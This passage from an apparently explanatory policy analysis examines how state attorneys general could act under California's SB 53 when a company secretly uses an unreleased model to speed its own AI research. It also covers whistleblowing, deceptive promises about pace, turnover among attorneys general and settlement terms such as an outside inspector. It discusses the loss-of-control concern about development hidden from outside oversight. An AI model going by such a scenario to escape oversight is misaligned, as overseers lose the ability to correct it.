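Finally, suppose a company has spent eight months using an unreleased model that lets its researchers build better AI systems twice as fast. Many people who worry about losing control of AI would consider this the most important of the three cases, because the company could get several generations ahead before anyone outside knew.

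The attorney general would have the least information in this case. The company would not have to publish a report on the model, and its summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use would go to the Office of Emergency Services, not the attorney general. The summaries might also leave out how fast research is moving, because a model that follows instructions and speeds up its developer's work is not among the causes of catastrophe listed in SB 53.

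An employee could report the model if she thought it created a substantial danger of one of those catastrophes, or if the company was ignoring what its framework says about internal use. She might hesitate, because a concern like "we are moving too fast" is hard to describe as a violation.

The state would have a better case if the company had lied. Several AI leaders publicly agreed in September 2026 that the industry should control its pace. If a company had promised to slow down and then secretly sped up, Bonta could call the promise deceptive. A judge could order the company to correct the statement and might impose a penalty. But the company could comply with the order by announcing that it was moving fast, without slowing down.

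OpenAI is a partial exception. Its senior staff must meet Bonta's office every quarter, so he could ask them whether the company has such a model and whether the nonprofit's safety committee has reviewed it. He has no similar arrangement with Anthropic, Google or Meta.

A judge is unlikely to stop the research under current law. The four nonprofits that sued five AI companies in November are asking a court for something close to that, but they could not point to a statute that bans the research. To give an attorney general a real case, the legislature would have to add this kind of research to SB 53, for example by requiring companies to report when AI does more than a certain share of their research.

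### New attorneys general and old lawsuits

Most of the attorneys general who won for the first time in November 2026 will take office in January. The lawsuits against OpenAI belong to the states, so a change of attorney general doesn't end them, but the new one can quickly narrow, settle or drop a case. Within days of taking office in January 2022, Virginia's Jason Miyares told the US Supreme Court that his state had switched sides in the case that later overturned *Roe v. Wade*.

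A successor is unlikely to drop a case about children and chatbots, since both parties support such cases, but is more likely to drop its less familiar parts. For example, if another lawyer replaced Brenna Bird as Iowa's attorney general, they would inherit a separate count about testing autonomous agents that they hadn't chosen to bring. Dropping that count would save the expense of expert witnesses, and few voters would notice.

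The eight positions proposed for SB 53 are permanent, unlike the antitrust ones, so experienced lawyers could keep an investigation going when a new attorney general takes office. SB 53 will also remain in force whoever holds the office, but nobody can make an attorney general enforce it.

Attorneys general have strong reasons to settle. A trial may not finish before their term ends, and a settlement lets them announce a result. They also have to consider the industry's value to their state. The California Senate Republican Caucus' *2026-27 Enacted Budget* says that tax revenue linked to AI is propping up the state's finances, and it puts general tax revenue over three years $18 billion above the governor's January forecast. The caucus is criticizing the governor's spending, so it has a reason to stress how fragile the state's finances are, but anyone negotiating for California would know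 that the state benefits when AI companies do well. Bonta has not obviously been lenient with those companies, since he sued OpenAI months after that budget passed.

OpenAI has its own reason to settle, because it expects to go public in 2027 or sooner and would have to describe the state's lawsuit to investors. Both sides may therefore want a deal within the next year.

A quick deal could be good for safety if it covered how OpenAI tests its models. It would be much less useful if OpenAI mainly paid money, because the next attorney general would learn nothing from a 2027 payment about a model built in 2029. If the deal instead required OpenAI to pay for an outside inspector for ten years, the inspector could report on later models to the attorney general's office. A successor with little interest in AI would still receive the reports, and one who cared would have evidence to act on before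 the next incident.
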